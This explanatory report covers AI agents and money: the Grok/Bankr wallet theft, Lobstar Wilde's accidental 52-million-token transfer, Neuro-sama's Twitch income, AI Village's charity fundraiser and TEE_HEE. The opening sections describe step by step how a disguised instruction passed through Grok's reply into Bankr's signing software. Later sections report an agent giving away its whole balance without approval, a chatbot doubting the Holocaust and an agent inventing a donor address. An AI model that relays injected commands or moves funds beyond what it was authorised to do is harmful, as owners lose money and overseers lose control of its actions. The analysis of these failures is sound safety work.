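The attacker then posted a public message to Grok containing a disguised payment instruction. Grok restated the instruction in plain English in a public reply that tagged Bankr's bot. Bankr's software treated the reply as a command from the wallet's owner, signed a transfer of three billion DRB and sent it to the blockchain. The attacker moved the tokens to a second wallet, sold them and deleted their X account within minutes.

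CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* places the failure at the handover between Grok and Bankr, where ordinary output from a language model became authority to spend. The attacker did not steal a private key or exploit a flaw in the blockchain's code. Grok had done a routine task, reworking text that a user supplied, and could not move the tokens itself. Bankr then received a short, clear order from the account it associated with the wallet. HivemindOS's *Bankr Documentation*, a copy of Bankr's guidance, says that a security layer checks every transaction for prompt injection. That check is hard to do reliably when another company's chatbot has already turned a disguised instruction into a plain one.

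The gift's role in the attack is less certain than news reports suggest. John's *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok's Wallet* relies on an X user called Jeremybtc for this claim. Grok also posted that the attack had followed the gift, but Grok reads X and may have been repeating what people there were saying. CryptoSlate treats the membership as one part of the explanation. In the guidance that HivemindOS copied, Bankr describes its original membership NFTs as collectibles that do not confer membership. If that rule already applied on 4 May, an original NFT could not have unlocked the wallet, but Bankr may equally have introduced the rule afterwards to close the gap.

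Bankr had known about the underlying weakness for almost fourteen months. 0xDeployer said that an earlier version of the agent ignored all replies from Grok to stop one language model from passing injected instructions to another. Bankr then rewrote the agent and left the block out. Checking the new version against the old one's list of safeguards could have prevented the theft.

John writes that the attacker left "an empty wallet", but the transaction she cites moved only DRB. The wallet had also earned fees in ether, and none of the reports describes a transfer of that ether.

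### How much came back

OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* estimates the loss at about $150,000 to $200,000. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* values the tokens at about $200,000, and John values them at $174,000. All of these are paper values, so the attacker probably received less.

0xDeployer said that 80% of the funds had been returned and that Bankr would discuss the other 20% with the DRB community. Based on the reported values, that 20% was worth $30,000 to $40,000. CryptoSlate mentions reports that the attacker kept some DRB as an informal bug bounty, the kind of reward companies pay for reporting security flaws.

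MEXC's *X user tricks Grok and Bankrbot into sending $200K* (2026), a news article reposted by a crypto exchange, says instead that Grok's wallet got everything back, converted into ether and USDC, a token designed to stay at one dollar. The 80% figure is more credible, because Bankr was directly involved in the recovery and would have had reason to announce a full return if there had been one. The article came out on the day of the theft, when its author could easily have mistaken one large incoming payment for the whole sum. But nobody has explained whether the 80% refers to the tokens' paper value or to what the attacker got for them, which could differ by thousands of dollars.

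The DRB Task Force, a group involved in the recovery, rejected Bankr's account and called the affair outright theft. According to BeInCrypto, the group claimed that the attacker offered to return 80% only after community members had obtained the attacker's personal details. The timing matters to any claim on the remaining 20%, which might be a fair reward for a researcher who reported a flaw and returned the money, but not for a thief who negotiated after being identified. The quick sale and the deleted account fit the Task Force's version better, though the claim about the personal details comes only from the Task Force.

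A full refund in ether and dollars would still have left DRB's holders worse off. Grok's tokens had sat unused, much like Buterin's Shiba Inu coins, so they did not push the price down. The sale put 3% of the supply back on the market. MEXC's article reports that DRB crashed and then recovered to its usual level, but the price changes FXEmpire lists suggest a slower recovery. On 12 May DRB was about 23% below the price implied by John's valuation of the stolen tokens, and on 19 May it was 4% below. Prices of small tokens swing for many reasons, so the theft may account for only part of the fall.

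### Who could move the money

After the theft, Bankr's team said that "whoever controls that account controls the wallet" and that Bankr "doesn't custody it or hold keys". 0xDeployer added that nobody at xAI administered the wallet. In effect, Bankr placed responsibility on xAI, which had not asked for the wallet.

xAI could probably have taken charge of it. Privy says that users can sign in to Bankr's website with their X credentials, so staff with access to Grok's account could have logged in to manage the wallet. There is no sign that they did. BeInCrypto, CryptoSlate and John all report statements from Bankr, and none quotes anyone at xAI. The company may have preferred to stay away from a memecoin it had not launched. Whether it owned the balance anyway is a question for property law.

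Bankr's claim to hold no keys may be accurate in a narrow sense, but it is little evidence of who controls the wallet. Privy's *Developer terms of service* (2025) allow a developer such as Bankr to receive authority to sign for its users, and to set up a server wallet over which the developer has ultimate authority, or "root-of-trust". Privy calls all its wallets self-custodial, which usually means that only the owner holds the key, but its definition includes wallets held by the developer. Privy also warns that it cannot guarantee that a server wallet will count as self-custodial from the developer's side.

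The documentation for Base, Coinbase's blockchain, is also unclear about who controls the keys. According to one page, Bankr stores and manages the keys to its agent wallets, but another page describes a Bankr wallet as "self-custodied". Both pages are about wallets that developers set up for their own agents, so Grok's may work differently.

The events are better evidence of who controlled the wallet. In March 2025 Bankr chose to ignore Grok's posts, which stopped them from causing any spending. In May 2026 its system signed a transfer that nobody at xAI had approved. Bankr therefore had much of the control over the wallet, whoever stored the key. The attacker could not log in to Grok's account or change its password, but one well-chosen request was enough to trigger the transfer because Bankr's software treated a post from the account as a decision by its owner.

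Privy's terms leave it with little responsibility. Privy keeps one fragment of each key, promises to protect it, and says it has no access to the wallets or their contents. Developers must configure server wallets, explain to users exactly who can sign, and obtain any consent required. They must also cover Privy's losses if someone brings a claim over a server wallet they configured. These terms bind only Bankr and Privy, but between the two companies they shift the cost of a case like this towards Bankr. The duty to inform users is hard to apply to Grok, because the chatbot could not give meaningful consent and, since sign-up was automatic, Bankr had no occasion to ask anyone at xAI.

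DRB's holders had the weakest formal position. Their tokens gave them no claim on Grok's wallet, and traders had paid the fees that filled it only as a cost of trading. But if the Task Force is right, members of the community did the work that got most of the money back, and Bankr agreed to consult them about the rest. They had a strong reason to act because the stolen tokens were DRB, which they also held.

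### Bankr's new limits and the later thefts

Bankr restored the block on Grok in a stricter form. BeInCrypto also lists optional controls for account owners, who can restrict which internet addresses may use their API keys (the credentials that let other software operate an account), limit what each key permits, or turn off all actions triggered by replies on X. Turning off those actions would have stopped the theft, but Grok's wallet had no one to do this, so Bankr's own block was its only real protection.

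Default spending limits are more useful for a neglected wallet. In May, CryptoSlate found approved-recipient lists and a read-only mode among the controls in Bankr's documentation. It mentioned no spending limit there and recommended one. Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* now describes a default limit of $500 per transaction and $500 in any 24 hours. An owner can also pause all transactions or restrict transfers to approved recipients. According to Bankr's developer notes, a newly approved recipient normally has to wait 24 hours, and Bankr rejects a transaction if a limit is on and it cannot work out the transaction's value.

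With those defaults in place, the software would have refused to send $174,000 of DRB. Someone taking $500 a day would have needed 348 days at a constant price, giving others plenty of time to notice. The undated help page does not specify whether the defaults cover wallets that already existed, such as Grok's. Bankr applies the limits when it broadcasts transactions, and an owner can change them only by logging in to the website, so a prompt injection could still produce a convincing order but could not raise the limit.

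Later in May an attacker got into 14 other Bankr wallets. Bankr halted transactions and promised to reimburse the affected users in full, according to BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* (2026). The report gives no cause, and the investigation was still going on. Bankr told users to create new seed phrases (the lists of words from which wallet software can regenerate private keys) on clean devices, cancel any open spending permissions, and scan for malware. Companies give much the same advice after many kinds of wallet theft, so it does not show whether the attacker stole from users' own computers, used Grok's weakness again, or got in some other way.

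Bankr kept expanding after the thefts. In November 2026 it connected its chat service to Coinbase, letting eligible users trade stocks and futures as well as crypto (EconoTimes, *Bankr Brings Coinbase Portfolio Access and Trading Into Chat*). Coinbase's sign-up page for AI agents describes limits that users set themselves.

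## Lobstar Wilde: gifts, fees and an accidental transfer

Nobody at xAI had asked for Grok's wallet, but Nik Pash, an engineer at OpenAI, deliberately gave his AI agent, Lobstar Wilde, a wallet with $50,000 in it and let the agent make transactions without his approval. On 22 February 2026, two days after its public launch, the agent tried to give a man on X about $300 worth of a memecoin but sent him 52 million tokens, worth hundreds of thousands of dollars on paper. Strangers had given the agent nearly all of those tokens, so Pash lost no more than the $300 purchase from his own $50,000.

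### Pash's money and the strangers' money

Pash, writing as pashpashpash in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, says he first ran the agent for some weeks with no money, no public account and nobody to talk to but him. He used OpenClaw, a framework for AI agents that can operate other software. He then gave the agent an X account, access to trading services, tools for searching the web and downloading books, and the wallet. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* dates the launch to 20 February, when Pash wrote on X that he had funded the wallet in SOL, Solana's currency, and told the agent to make no mistakes.

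Pash delegated the $50,000 to the agent, but he has described its purpose in two ways. According to SolanaFloor and ForkLog, he told the agent to turn it into $1 million. In his retrospective, he says he told the agent to be itself, have fun and do whatever it wanted with the money. Giving money away went against the first instruction but was consistent with the second. SolanaFloor also reports that Pash preferred shaping an agent's personality and motives to listing things it must not do, and he mentions no cap on what the agent could send.

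Within hours of the launch, strangers created a token called LOBSTAR, directed its creator fees to the agent's wallet and sent the wallet 5% of the supply of about one billion tokens. MEXC's *Solana AI agent loses $441K worth of meme tokens in donation error* (2026) says that the agent issued the token, but Pash, SolanaFloor and ForkLog all say outsiders did. The gifts and fees went to the wallet that already held Pash's SOL, and the agent could spend any of these funds.

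The strangers' share soon exceeded his. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Lobstar Wilde agent accumulates $1.1M in wallet, heavily invested in Lobstar token* (2026) reports that the wallet was worth $1.1 million on paper within 24 hours, including $661,000 of LOBSTAR, and that LOBSTAR's holders were urging the agent to concentrate only on their token.

### What the restart erased

After the agent processed Georges Bataille's *The Accursed Share*, which Pash summarises as a book about why excess wealth must be squandered, it began giving tokens to people who begged for money in replies to its posts. Each time, it bought a few hundred dollars of LOBSTAR, sent the tokens to one person and published a mocking comment.

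OpenClaw keeps an agent's information in three places. The conversation context holds recent messages and the results of the agent's actions, and the model reads it before writing each response. Workspace files on disk describe the agent's personality and tools and hold its long-term notes. OpenClaw adds these files to the prompt whenever a session starts. A search index lets the agent search the files by meaning. When the conversation context is nearly full, OpenClaw prompts the model to save anything important to the files, then replaces the older messages with a summary.

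On 22 February the saving step never ran. The agent had produced a tool call with a name longer than the 200 characters the model's provider allowed. Every later request included the faulty message, so the provider rejected each one before the model could process it. Pash found the agent stalled after more than six hours. He tried to trigger the summary by hand, but that also required a working request to the model. He had to start a new session with an empty context.

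The agent's personality file, library and notes survived, but it had never recorded the 5% gift in any of them. Pash told it to catch up by reading its old conversations. From these it learned that it used to give tokens to beggars, and it began doing so again.

An X user called treasure David then wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL, about $320, for treatment. The agent bought roughly $300 of LOBSTAR and checked its balance only after the purchase. It mistook the whole balance for the tokens it had just bought and sent it all. Chloe (2026), in *"Uncle was pinched by a lobster" tricked out of 440,000 dollars*, gives the exact number of tokens as 52,439,283.

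The agent read a correct balance but lacked the earlier one, which would have shown how few of the tokens were new. A rough price check would also have exposed the error, since $300 for 52 million tokens implies that the entire supply was worth less than $6,000, when it was then worth millions. Pash says that knowledge of the gift existed only in the crashed session. But the agent had read transcripts of that session, so it may have had access to the information. Pash does not explain why the agent missed it.

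ForkLog reports a rival theory from an X user called Branch, who suggested that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, but misread a number from the wallet software and sent a thousand times too many. Chloe lists this as a second fault alongside the lost wallet information, but Pash's explanation makes it unnecessary. An agent that mistook its balance for its purchase would send its entire balance, which a thousandfold error would match only by coincidence. The agent blamed its poor arithmetic, according to MEXC's article, but a language model's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence, and the agent's post about the transfer also misstated the 4 SOL as "four dollars".

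Pash at first suspected prompt injection. The story about the uncle did help the sender get a gift from the agent, but the agent was already giving money to people with such stories, and the sender asked for no more than 4 SOL in the message.

### What the tokens were worth

Reports put the loss at between $250,000 and $450,000, all paper values. The agent posted that it had given away a quarter of a million dollars. ForkLog uses that figure for the time of the transfer and $440,000 for the time of its report. Godbole (2026), in *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile to X sad story*, gives $441,788, from the transaction record that the agent displayed. Websites that show blockchain transactions often convert old transfers at the latest price, which may explain the different values.

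SolanaFloor reports that the recipient sold the tokens within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000. MEXC's article says that LOBSTAR had only $300,000 of liquidity at the time, a figure that usually counts both the tokens and the money in a pool. Under the standard pricing rule, a pool with half of that in SOL would have paid him at least $94,000, so liquidity was probably much lower when he sold. He then put much of the $40,000 into a new token named after him, and its price collapsed within minutes. MEXC's *SOL AI bot misfires, sends $250k LOBSTAR, holder nets ~$6k* (2026) estimates that he ended up with a few thousand dollars.

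| Amount | What it measures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | Paper value at the transfer, by the agent's own estimate | ForkLog |
| $441,788 | Paper value on the transaction record | Godbole |
| About $40,000 | What the recipient's sale brought in | SolanaFloor |
| About $6,000 | What he had left after buying the other token | MEXC |
| Almost $550,000 | Paper value of the same tokens after the price recovered | SolanaFloor |
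| Over $300,000 | Everything in the agent's wallet at the end of the day | Pash |

If the agent had sold the tokens all at once that afternoon, it would also have received about $40,000. That is a better measure of the immediate loss than the $450,000 in Pash's title, although a patient seller could have received more over the next day. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* classes the event as an incident that harmed property. It is hard to say whose property was harmed, because Pash had never paid for the 5% and the strangers who sent it had already given it away. The people most likely to have lost money were LOBSTAR holders who sold during the slump that followed the recipient's sale.

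### How the loss brought in fees

According to Pash's retrospective, LOBSTAR's market capitalisation rose past its pre-slump level within an hour. The agent's post about the mistake got a thousand likes in twenty minutes and about 600,000 views by the end of the day. People who shared the post to call the agent an idiot also advertised the token. Some of their readers traded it, and each trade paid a fee into the agent's wallet. According to SolanaFloor, traders exchanged about $42 million of LOBSTAR over 24 hours, and its market capitalisation reached roughly $13 million.

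The gifts to beggars had worked the same way on a smaller scale. Pash calls the arrangement "a self-sustaining machine powered by charity and humiliation in equal measure". Whether it sustained itself depended on the fee rate, which neither he nor SolanaFloor gives. At 0.5%, a $300 gift would pay for itself if the publicity led to $60,000 of extra trading. At that rate, $42 million of trading would yield $210,000 in fees. At the 0.05% that Pump.fun's exchange paid creators when it introduced the scheme in 2025, $42 million of trading would yield $21,000.

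Pash says the wallet ended the day with more than $300,000, and MEXC's article on the donation error gives $324,000. If his original $50,000 was still there, between $250,000 and $274,000 came from strangers or from the agent's trades. MEXC mentions new memecoins among the donations, so part of that amount was again paper value.

The accident may not have made the wallet richer. Pash compares the evening's total with the $50,000 he had put in, but that baseline leaves out everything strangers had sent before the mistake. The Bitcoin Street Journal reported that the wallet held $439,000 in assets other than LOBSTAR by the end of its first day, which is more than Pash reports after the accident. The article is only a few sentences long and does not list those assets. If they were mostly other gifted memecoins, their prices could have fallen in the meantime.

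Still, the accident clearly increased trading, and the fees rose whether people were buying or selling. Pash had a reputational reason to prevent such mistakes, but the fees gave him no financial reason to do so.

### Paying people to go outside

The agent spent much of the rest of the day offering people money for small tasks. Pash describes a man in Washington, DC, who sat at the Lincoln Memorial for thirty minutes without his phone, and a woman in Málaga who asked a stranger on a beach what she was waiting for. A man in Utah walked towards a mountain until he had to climb, went up an unnamed peak in the snow and wrote a letter about what he imagined on the other side. ForkLog reports that other tasks included throwing a stone into a river and writing a poem.

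The agent paid $500 to each person whose work it accepted. SolanaFloor and ForkLog report that it paid in LOBSTAR, so it must have bought or received more tokens after giving away its whole stock. Recipients could sell payments this small at close to the market price, unlike the gift of 52 million tokens.

Participants sent photographs or videos as proof, and the agent decided whether to accept them. It disqualified three people for submitting AI-generated images or pictures from Google searches. Those rejections show that it did some checking, but not how many fakes it accepted. Pash gives no total for the payments. Anyone the agent wrongly rejected could have appealed only to the agent or to Pash.

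He also does not say whose money paid for the tasks, and it may be impossible to tell, because his SOL and the traders' fees were in one wallet. The tasks gave the agent material for its posts, which helped keep the trading going, but they did nothing directly to turn $50,000 into $1 million.

### Whether the accident was staged

Many traders doubted that the transfer was a mistake, because it made the agent famous and raised the price of its token, and Pash controlled the software that had made it. Godbole quotes an X user who called it "a wild publicity" and pointed out that the recipient had moved his $40,000 to another wallet that already held $50,000. MEXC's *AI Crypto Trading Bot Sends $441K by Mistake, Then Token Surges 190%* (2026) reports speculation that the recipient's wallet belonged to someone connected with the agent's creator, but says no verified evidence supports it.

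The second wallet is weak evidence that the recipient was connected to Pash. If it belonged to him, it suggests only that he was not short of money and lied when he begged for $320. ForkLog notes that the agent's name alludes to Oscar Wilde's story "The Model Millionaire", in which a man gives his last coin to a beggar who turns out to be a rich baron. The agent already had this name and a habit of giving to beggars, so it was likely to eventually pay someone who did not need the money, even though the resemblance to the story looks planned.

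The recipient's behaviour is the best evidence against a plot. An accomplice who knew that publicity was coming would have had good reason to wait. The recipient instead sold at once, pushing down the price of the token that the stunt would have been meant to promote, and got $40,000 for tokens that were soon worth over half a million on paper. He then lost most of the proceeds on another memecoin, much more like an ordinary gambler with a windfall. A very careful conspirator might have accepted these losses to make the story convincing, but the agent had already attracted thousands of followers without giving away more than a few hundred dollars at a time.

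Pash's retrospective is also some evidence, because it describes a specific fault that other OpenClaw users could recognise and it reflects poorly on him as an engineer. But it is his own account, and the full session log would be stronger evidence because it would show which balance the agent read and what the agent wrote before it sent the tokens.

MEXC's article on the donation error also raises the possibility that the agent made the mistake deliberately to attract attention. The agent's routine did link gifts with publicity. But its earlier gifts had been worth a few hundred dollars each, and the loss of its balance information explains the much larger transfer without assuming it was deliberate.

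### The token and the agent after February

LOBSTAR peaked at just over 1.5 cents on 23 February, the day after the transfer. The exchange Bitrue began offering futures on it on 24 February that let traders bet up to ten times their stake, according to CMC AI's *Latest Lobstar (LOBSTAR) News Update* (2026), a machine-written digest. The price then fell for months. Trust Wallet's *Lobstar (Lobstar)* gives a market capitalisation of $1.46 million on 17 May. By about June it was $323,000, according to CoinMarketCap's *Lobstar price*, and the token had lost 97.9% of its peak value.

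At that price, the 52.4 million tokens were worth about $17,000 on paper. The recipient had received more than twice that from his hasty sale, which looked foolish in February. Fees had also fallen. CoinMarketCap shows about $57,000 of trading in a day, which would earn the wallet about $280 at a 0.5% fee, not enough to pay for one of the agent's tasks.

The agent's X account seems to have gone quiet for a time in the spring, since CMC AI quotes a trader who welcomed its "coming back" on 6 April. The digest describes the agent as still controlling a treasury, but does not give the balance or mention whether Pash ever took back his $50,000.

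## Neuro-sama and AI Village: donations through ordinary platforms

The public can fund an AI persona without cryptocurrency. Neuro-sama is an AI character that talks, sings and plays games on Twitch, Amazon's live-streaming site. Viewers there have spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on it within a few hours. Twitch pays Neuro-sama's creator, a British programmer who uses the name Vedal and owns the channel. AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents ran a charity fundraiser, raised far less, and all donations went to charities.

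### How Twitch viewers pay

Neuro-sama began in 2018 as a program that played the rhythm game osu!, according to Tubefilter's *An AI VTuber is setting world records on Twitch*. In December 2022 Vedal relaunched it as a VTuber, a streamer who appears as an animated character. Most VTubers are human performers, but a language model writes Neuro-sama's lines and text-to-speech software voices them. A second AI character, Evil Neuro, shares the channel. By 2023 the project was Vedal's full-time job, according to Daily Dot's *An AI-powered VTuber has become the top Twitch streamer*.

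Viewers pay mainly through subscriptions and Bits. A subscription is a monthly payment to a channel, and a viewer can buy one as a gift for someone else. Bits are credits that viewers buy from Twitch and spend on a channel, often with a chat message attached. Twitch pays the streamer $1 for every 100 Bits.

A surge of either can set off a Hype Train, a timed group challenge. Viewers have five minutes to reach the next level, each level takes more money than the last, and reaching one resets the clock (Iyer 2025, *Vedal's AI VTuber Neuro-sama shatters Twitch Hype Train record again*). Contributors earn special emotes, which are small pictures used in chat. Every December Vedal also starts a subathon, a continuous stream in which new subscriptions add time to a countdown. A new subscription during the subathon therefore extends the stream and also counts toward any Hype Train under way.

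Neuro-sama's channel has broken the Hype Train record three times. PCGamesN's *With Valorant's help, this AI VTuber just beat a massive Twitch world* covered the first time.

| Date | Level | Subscriptions | Bits | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2025 | 111 | 84,904 | 1,201,225 | PCGamesN |
| 23 December 2025 | 123 | 118,989 | 1,000,073 | Iyer |
| Early January 2026 | 126 | 126,273 | 1,194,921 | Daily Dot |

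These figures count subscriptions bought during each hype train, which some reports confuse with the channel's total active subscriptions. TechRadar's *Twitch’s most subscribed streamer is not human* compares "nearly 85,000" active subscribers in January 2025 with more than 160,000 a year later, which would mean the audience almost doubled. PCGamesN counted over 142,000 active subscribers just after the first record, so the growth was much smaller.

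The total of about 160,000 still made the channel the most subscribed on Twitch, well ahead of the human streamer Jynxzi with around 74,000. It passed 328,900 later in January, according to Robots Over Dinosaurs' *This AI VTuber Just Beat A Huge Twitch Record*. By about the end of the month it had dropped to 75,491, and *Jynxzi dethrones Vedal987’s AI VTuber Neuro-sama as most-subscribed Twitch streamer* reported that Jynxzi was back in first place. Many of the subscriptions were gifts, which lapse after a month unless the recipient starts paying. But some of January's gifts should still have been active, so the two totals may have been counted differently. Neuro-sama was still streaming in November 2026, when The Daily Superchat's *Neuro-sama Plays Uno With Amalee, Geega and Matarakan* covered one of its games.

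### What the first record earned

Tubefilter estimated Vedal's income from the January 2025 train by multiplying 84,904 subscriptions by $4.99 and assuming that he kept half. That gives about $212,000, and the Bits add $12,000.

The price in this estimate was out of date. Twitch had raised the US price to $5.99 in July 2024, according to Dexerto's *Twitch raises subscription price in over 30 countries* (2024). But prices vary by country, and some viewers may have bought more expensive tiers.

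Twitch (2022) described a baseline streamer share of half of net revenue, so the streamer gets less than half of the list price if Twitch first deducts any costs. Tubefilter (2024) reported that some streamers would get 60% or 70%, and that Twitch had removed a $100,000 cap on earnings at the top rate. Channels qualify for these higher shares through recurring subscriptions (Minton, 2025). Vedal's channel had peaked at about 55,000 subscribers and may well have qualified.

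The official account of the video game Valorant, rather than fans, gave more than 18,000 of the subscriptions in a promotion that added gifts whenever a viewer bought at least five. PCGamesN does not say whether Vedal earned his usual share on these.

| Subscriptions counted | Price | Vedal's share | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84,904 | $4.99 | 50% | $212,000 |
| 66,904, leaving out Valorant's gifts | $4.99 | 50% | $167,000 |
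| 84,904 | $5.99 | 50% | $254,000 |
| 84,904 | $5.99 | 70% | $356,000 |

All four results are before deducting tax and the cost of running the AI system. For the third record, *Vedal987 smashes Twitch Hype Train record for third time* values the 126,273 subscriptions at $630,102, but this is what viewers would have paid at $4.99 each, and half of it would be about $315,000.

The AI may explain less of this income than the headlines suggest, since a devoted audience racing a Hype Train's five-minute clock will evidently spend heavily on a human as well. The previous record belonged to a human streamer, Jason Hall, whose viewers bought 54,380 subscriptions and more than 8.2 million Bits in April 2024. On Tubefilter's assumptions, he earned about $218,000, almost the same as the $224,000 for Neuro-sama. Hype Trains account for more than a third of all viewer spending on Twitch, according to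 a company statement reported in Gaming Careers' *Issue #226*.

Twitch's payouts are private, so outsiders can only estimate them. But Vedal receives ordinary money, whereas the fortune in Truth Terminal's wallet was mostly on paper.

### Vedal's account and Twitch's rules

The channel is in Vedal's name, and the agreement with Twitch is his. In Gaming Careers' *Issue #173*, Twitch's chief executive, Dan Clancy, says that streamers must earn Affiliate status before they can withdraw money, partly so that Twitch can prevent fraud. Until then, they can spend their earnings only on Twitch. These checks are imperfect. Streams Charts describes criminals who bought Bits with stolen payment details and sent them to accounts that then collected real payouts. But the checks do prevent an AI system from acquiring a Twitch income by answering a question about names, as Grok apparently did on Bankr.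 Neither Tubefilter nor the Daily Dot describes any link between Neuro-sama's software and the payouts, so a viewer who persuaded it to promise money would presumably receive none.

Vedal openly treats the money as his. After the first record, he told viewers that it had changed his life. In January 2026, while the subathon was still running, he asked them to "Give it a rest" because they had given him "and the twins more than we need". Evil Neuro objected and pleaded for more time on the countdown. The quarrel was probably part of the entertainment, but an AI character was still asking for payments that would go to its operator, who had just said he didn't need them.

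Twitch also has power over the channel. In January 2023 it suspended Vedal's account for two weeks for "hateful conduct" (Kotaku, 2023). Vedal said he was unsure why. Two weeks earlier, a viewer had asked Neuro-sama about the Holocaust, and it had replied "I'm not sure if I believe it". Anime News Network (2023) points out that Twitch's rules prohibit Holocaust denial, which makes this remark the most likely cause. In an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Vedal blamed such remarks on the system's attempts to be witty about whatever viewers said, and said he had been working to counter them. He planned to appeal and to work on upgrades while off air.

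The suspension gave Vedal a financial reason to restrain what his AI system said. Nik Pash had no such reason with Lobstar Wilde, whose trading fees rose after its worst mistake. Twitch can suspend an account at any time and for any reason, according to ConductAtlas' *Termination and Account Suspension*, a summary of Twitch's terms. A ban does not always stop the income, however. Dexerto's *Twitch has been charging users for subscriptions to permabanned streamers for years* quotes a streamer who lost his account in July 2024 and showed payments from Twitch up to February 2025.

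### What viewers think they are paying for

The best evidence is *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM* (Ye, Chen et al., 2025), which surveyed 334 of Neuro-sama's fans, interviewed 12 and analysed about 20 hours of its streams. About 140 of the fans surveyed (42%) had paid. Of these, 81% said they wanted to express affection for Neuro-sama and 77% to support Vedal and his work, so at least 58% gave both reasons. Most payers apparently saw no conflict between liking the character and funding the man who runs it.

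These fans also knew that Neuro-sama was an AI. In the survey, 72% accepted a description of Neuro-sama as a technical project by excellent developers, and 69% accepted "an electronic daughter requiring care and interaction", so many accepted both. In the interviews, one fan described treating Neuro-sama as a real person, and another compared the attachment to liking anime and games. Some viewers became loyal after a birthday stream for Evil Neuro, which they thought was given unfairly few resources. People can resent a character's poor treatment without believing that the character owns anything.

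Ye and colleagues also used an AI model to sort 838 paid messages by purpose. A researcher checked 50 of the model's classifications and agreed with all of them. They found that 85% of the messages were attempts to steer the stream, for example with a question or an instruction. More than half of the paid messages to the two human VTubers in the comparison were reactions to something the streamer had already said or done. Many of Neuro-sama's viewers were evidently paying for a turn in the conversation, which is closer to a purchase than a donation.

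That finding covers only a small part of the money. According to Tubefilter's figures, Bits made up about 5% of the income from the first record and subscriptions made up the rest. A viewer who gives ten subscriptions during a Hype Train may want to help break the record, lengthen the subathon or earn an emote, and an analysis of paid messages cannot separate these motives. Ye and colleagues recruited survey respondents largely through fan groups and offered plush toys of Neuro-sama as prizes, and more than half of the respondents watched almost daily. Their answers may not apply to people who pay once in the excitement of a record attempt.

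Ye and colleagues conclude that income from paid messages was steadier for Neuro-sama than for the two human streamers. They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every stream earns the same and close to 1 when a single stream earns everything. Neuro-sama scored 0.24, and the human streamers scored 0.35 and 0.41. But they left out special events, so the result describes only ordinary streams, and 68% of payers said they paid mainly on special occasions. Over a whole year, income probably peaks sharply around the subathon.

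### AI Village's fundraiser

AI Village's donors gave to a charity, and the AI agents only asked for donations. AI Digest, a British non-profit according to Shaastra, launched the project in April 2025. It gave four language models a computer each, internet access and a shared chat room that the public could join. Their goal was to raise as much money for charity as they could. They worked about two hours a day over 30 days while anyone could watch, and AI Digest replaced some of them with newer models during that time.

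In *Introducing the AI Village*, Binksmith describes how the agents searched the web, compared charities in a spreadsheet and chose Helen Keller International. They created a page on JustGiving, a fundraising site, and collected $300 in the first week. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* reports that by the end they had raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. The total of $1,984 is about $33 for each hour the village ran.

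Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models, did most of the useful work. It set up the first JustGiving page, ran an account on X, held a question-and-answer session and sent a press release. It also drafted a thank-you email to donors but made up the address, and a human had to point this out. AI Digest's staff moderated the chat and urged the agents to stop writing so many documents. One viewer helped by suggesting how to make a profile picture, while others hindered the agents by asking for games, maths lessons and a travel plan for Warsaw.

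AI Digest repeated the fundraiser in 2026 with much more capable models, this time for Doctors Without Borders, and raised only $510. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, mainly blames a smaller audience, because viewers had been the main donors the year before. Humans could no longer join the chat, and an AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty. The agents also aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents. One version of Claude wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on a small blogging site for AI systems. The staff had also restricted outreach. According to AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, agents needed approval before contacting people who had not asked to hear from them.

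Tekofsky acknowledges that too much changed between the two years to isolate one cause of the drop. Still, it suggests that donations depended more on how many people were watching than on how capable the agents were. The tokens and trading fees that Truth Terminal and Lobstar Wilde received also depended more on audience size than on capability, although the buyers in those cases hoped for a profit.

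Raising money for a named charity differs from accumulating it because the agents never hold the money. Donors paid through a fundraising site that passed the money to the charity, so an agent could not give it away after a prompt injection or lose it through an arithmetic mistake. The agents did not know how much they had raised. In 2026 they spent weeks trying to beat a first-year total of $232, the amount on a single page, until staff told them the real figure was $1,984. Lobstar Wilde lost 52 million tokens through a similar misunderstanding about a balance, but at AI Village the mistake only made the target too low.

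The donors also knew in advance what their money was for, and they could judge Helen Keller International on its record. People who sent assets to Truth Terminal had to rely on promises Andy Ayrey made later. Donors still depended on the agents to publicize the campaign honestly. In 2026 the campaign's most active human supporter complained that its automatic thank-you letters were misleading because they were not personal and did not come from the agents. A successful appeal gave the agents no money to spend on the next one, so they could not use their popularity to build up a fund they controlled.

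In AI Digest's launch post, Binksmith raised the possibility of later giving the agents access to money, perhaps as payment for completing tasks that viewers set.

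## TEE_HEE and Spore.fun: agents whose operators do not hold the keys

Andy Ayrey, Nik Pash and Vedal could all spend the money that their AI personas attracted. In October 2024, Nous Research, an AI company, and Teleport, a project of the blockchain firm Flashbots, tried to build a persona whose makers could not spend its money. They released TEE_HEE, a chatbot with an X account and an Ethereum wallet, and set up its software to generate the account's password and the wallet's private key so that no human would see them. Two months later Phala, a company that rents out protected hardware, started Spore.fun, where AI agents issued tokens to pay for their own computing. In both experiments the operators gave up the keys but could still stop the agents.

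### The problem with Truth Terminal

In *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* (2024), Nous Research calls the difficulty of telling a bot's actions from its operator's the "mechanical turk problem", after an eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside. The paper's main example is Truth Terminal. Because Ayrey held the account's password and the wallet's keys, observers could not have told his posts or payments from the bot's.

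A promise not to interfere would not have settled the matter, because people who have seen a password cannot prove they have forgotten it. The doubt could also hurt a token's price, as it did nine days before TEE_HEE's launch, when GOAT plunged because of a spelling mistake that looked human.

### How a program gets a key that nobody else has

Phones check fingerprints and guard cryptographic keys in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of the processor, according to *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026). TEE_HEE ran on Intel's TDX, a TEE large enough to hold a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system.

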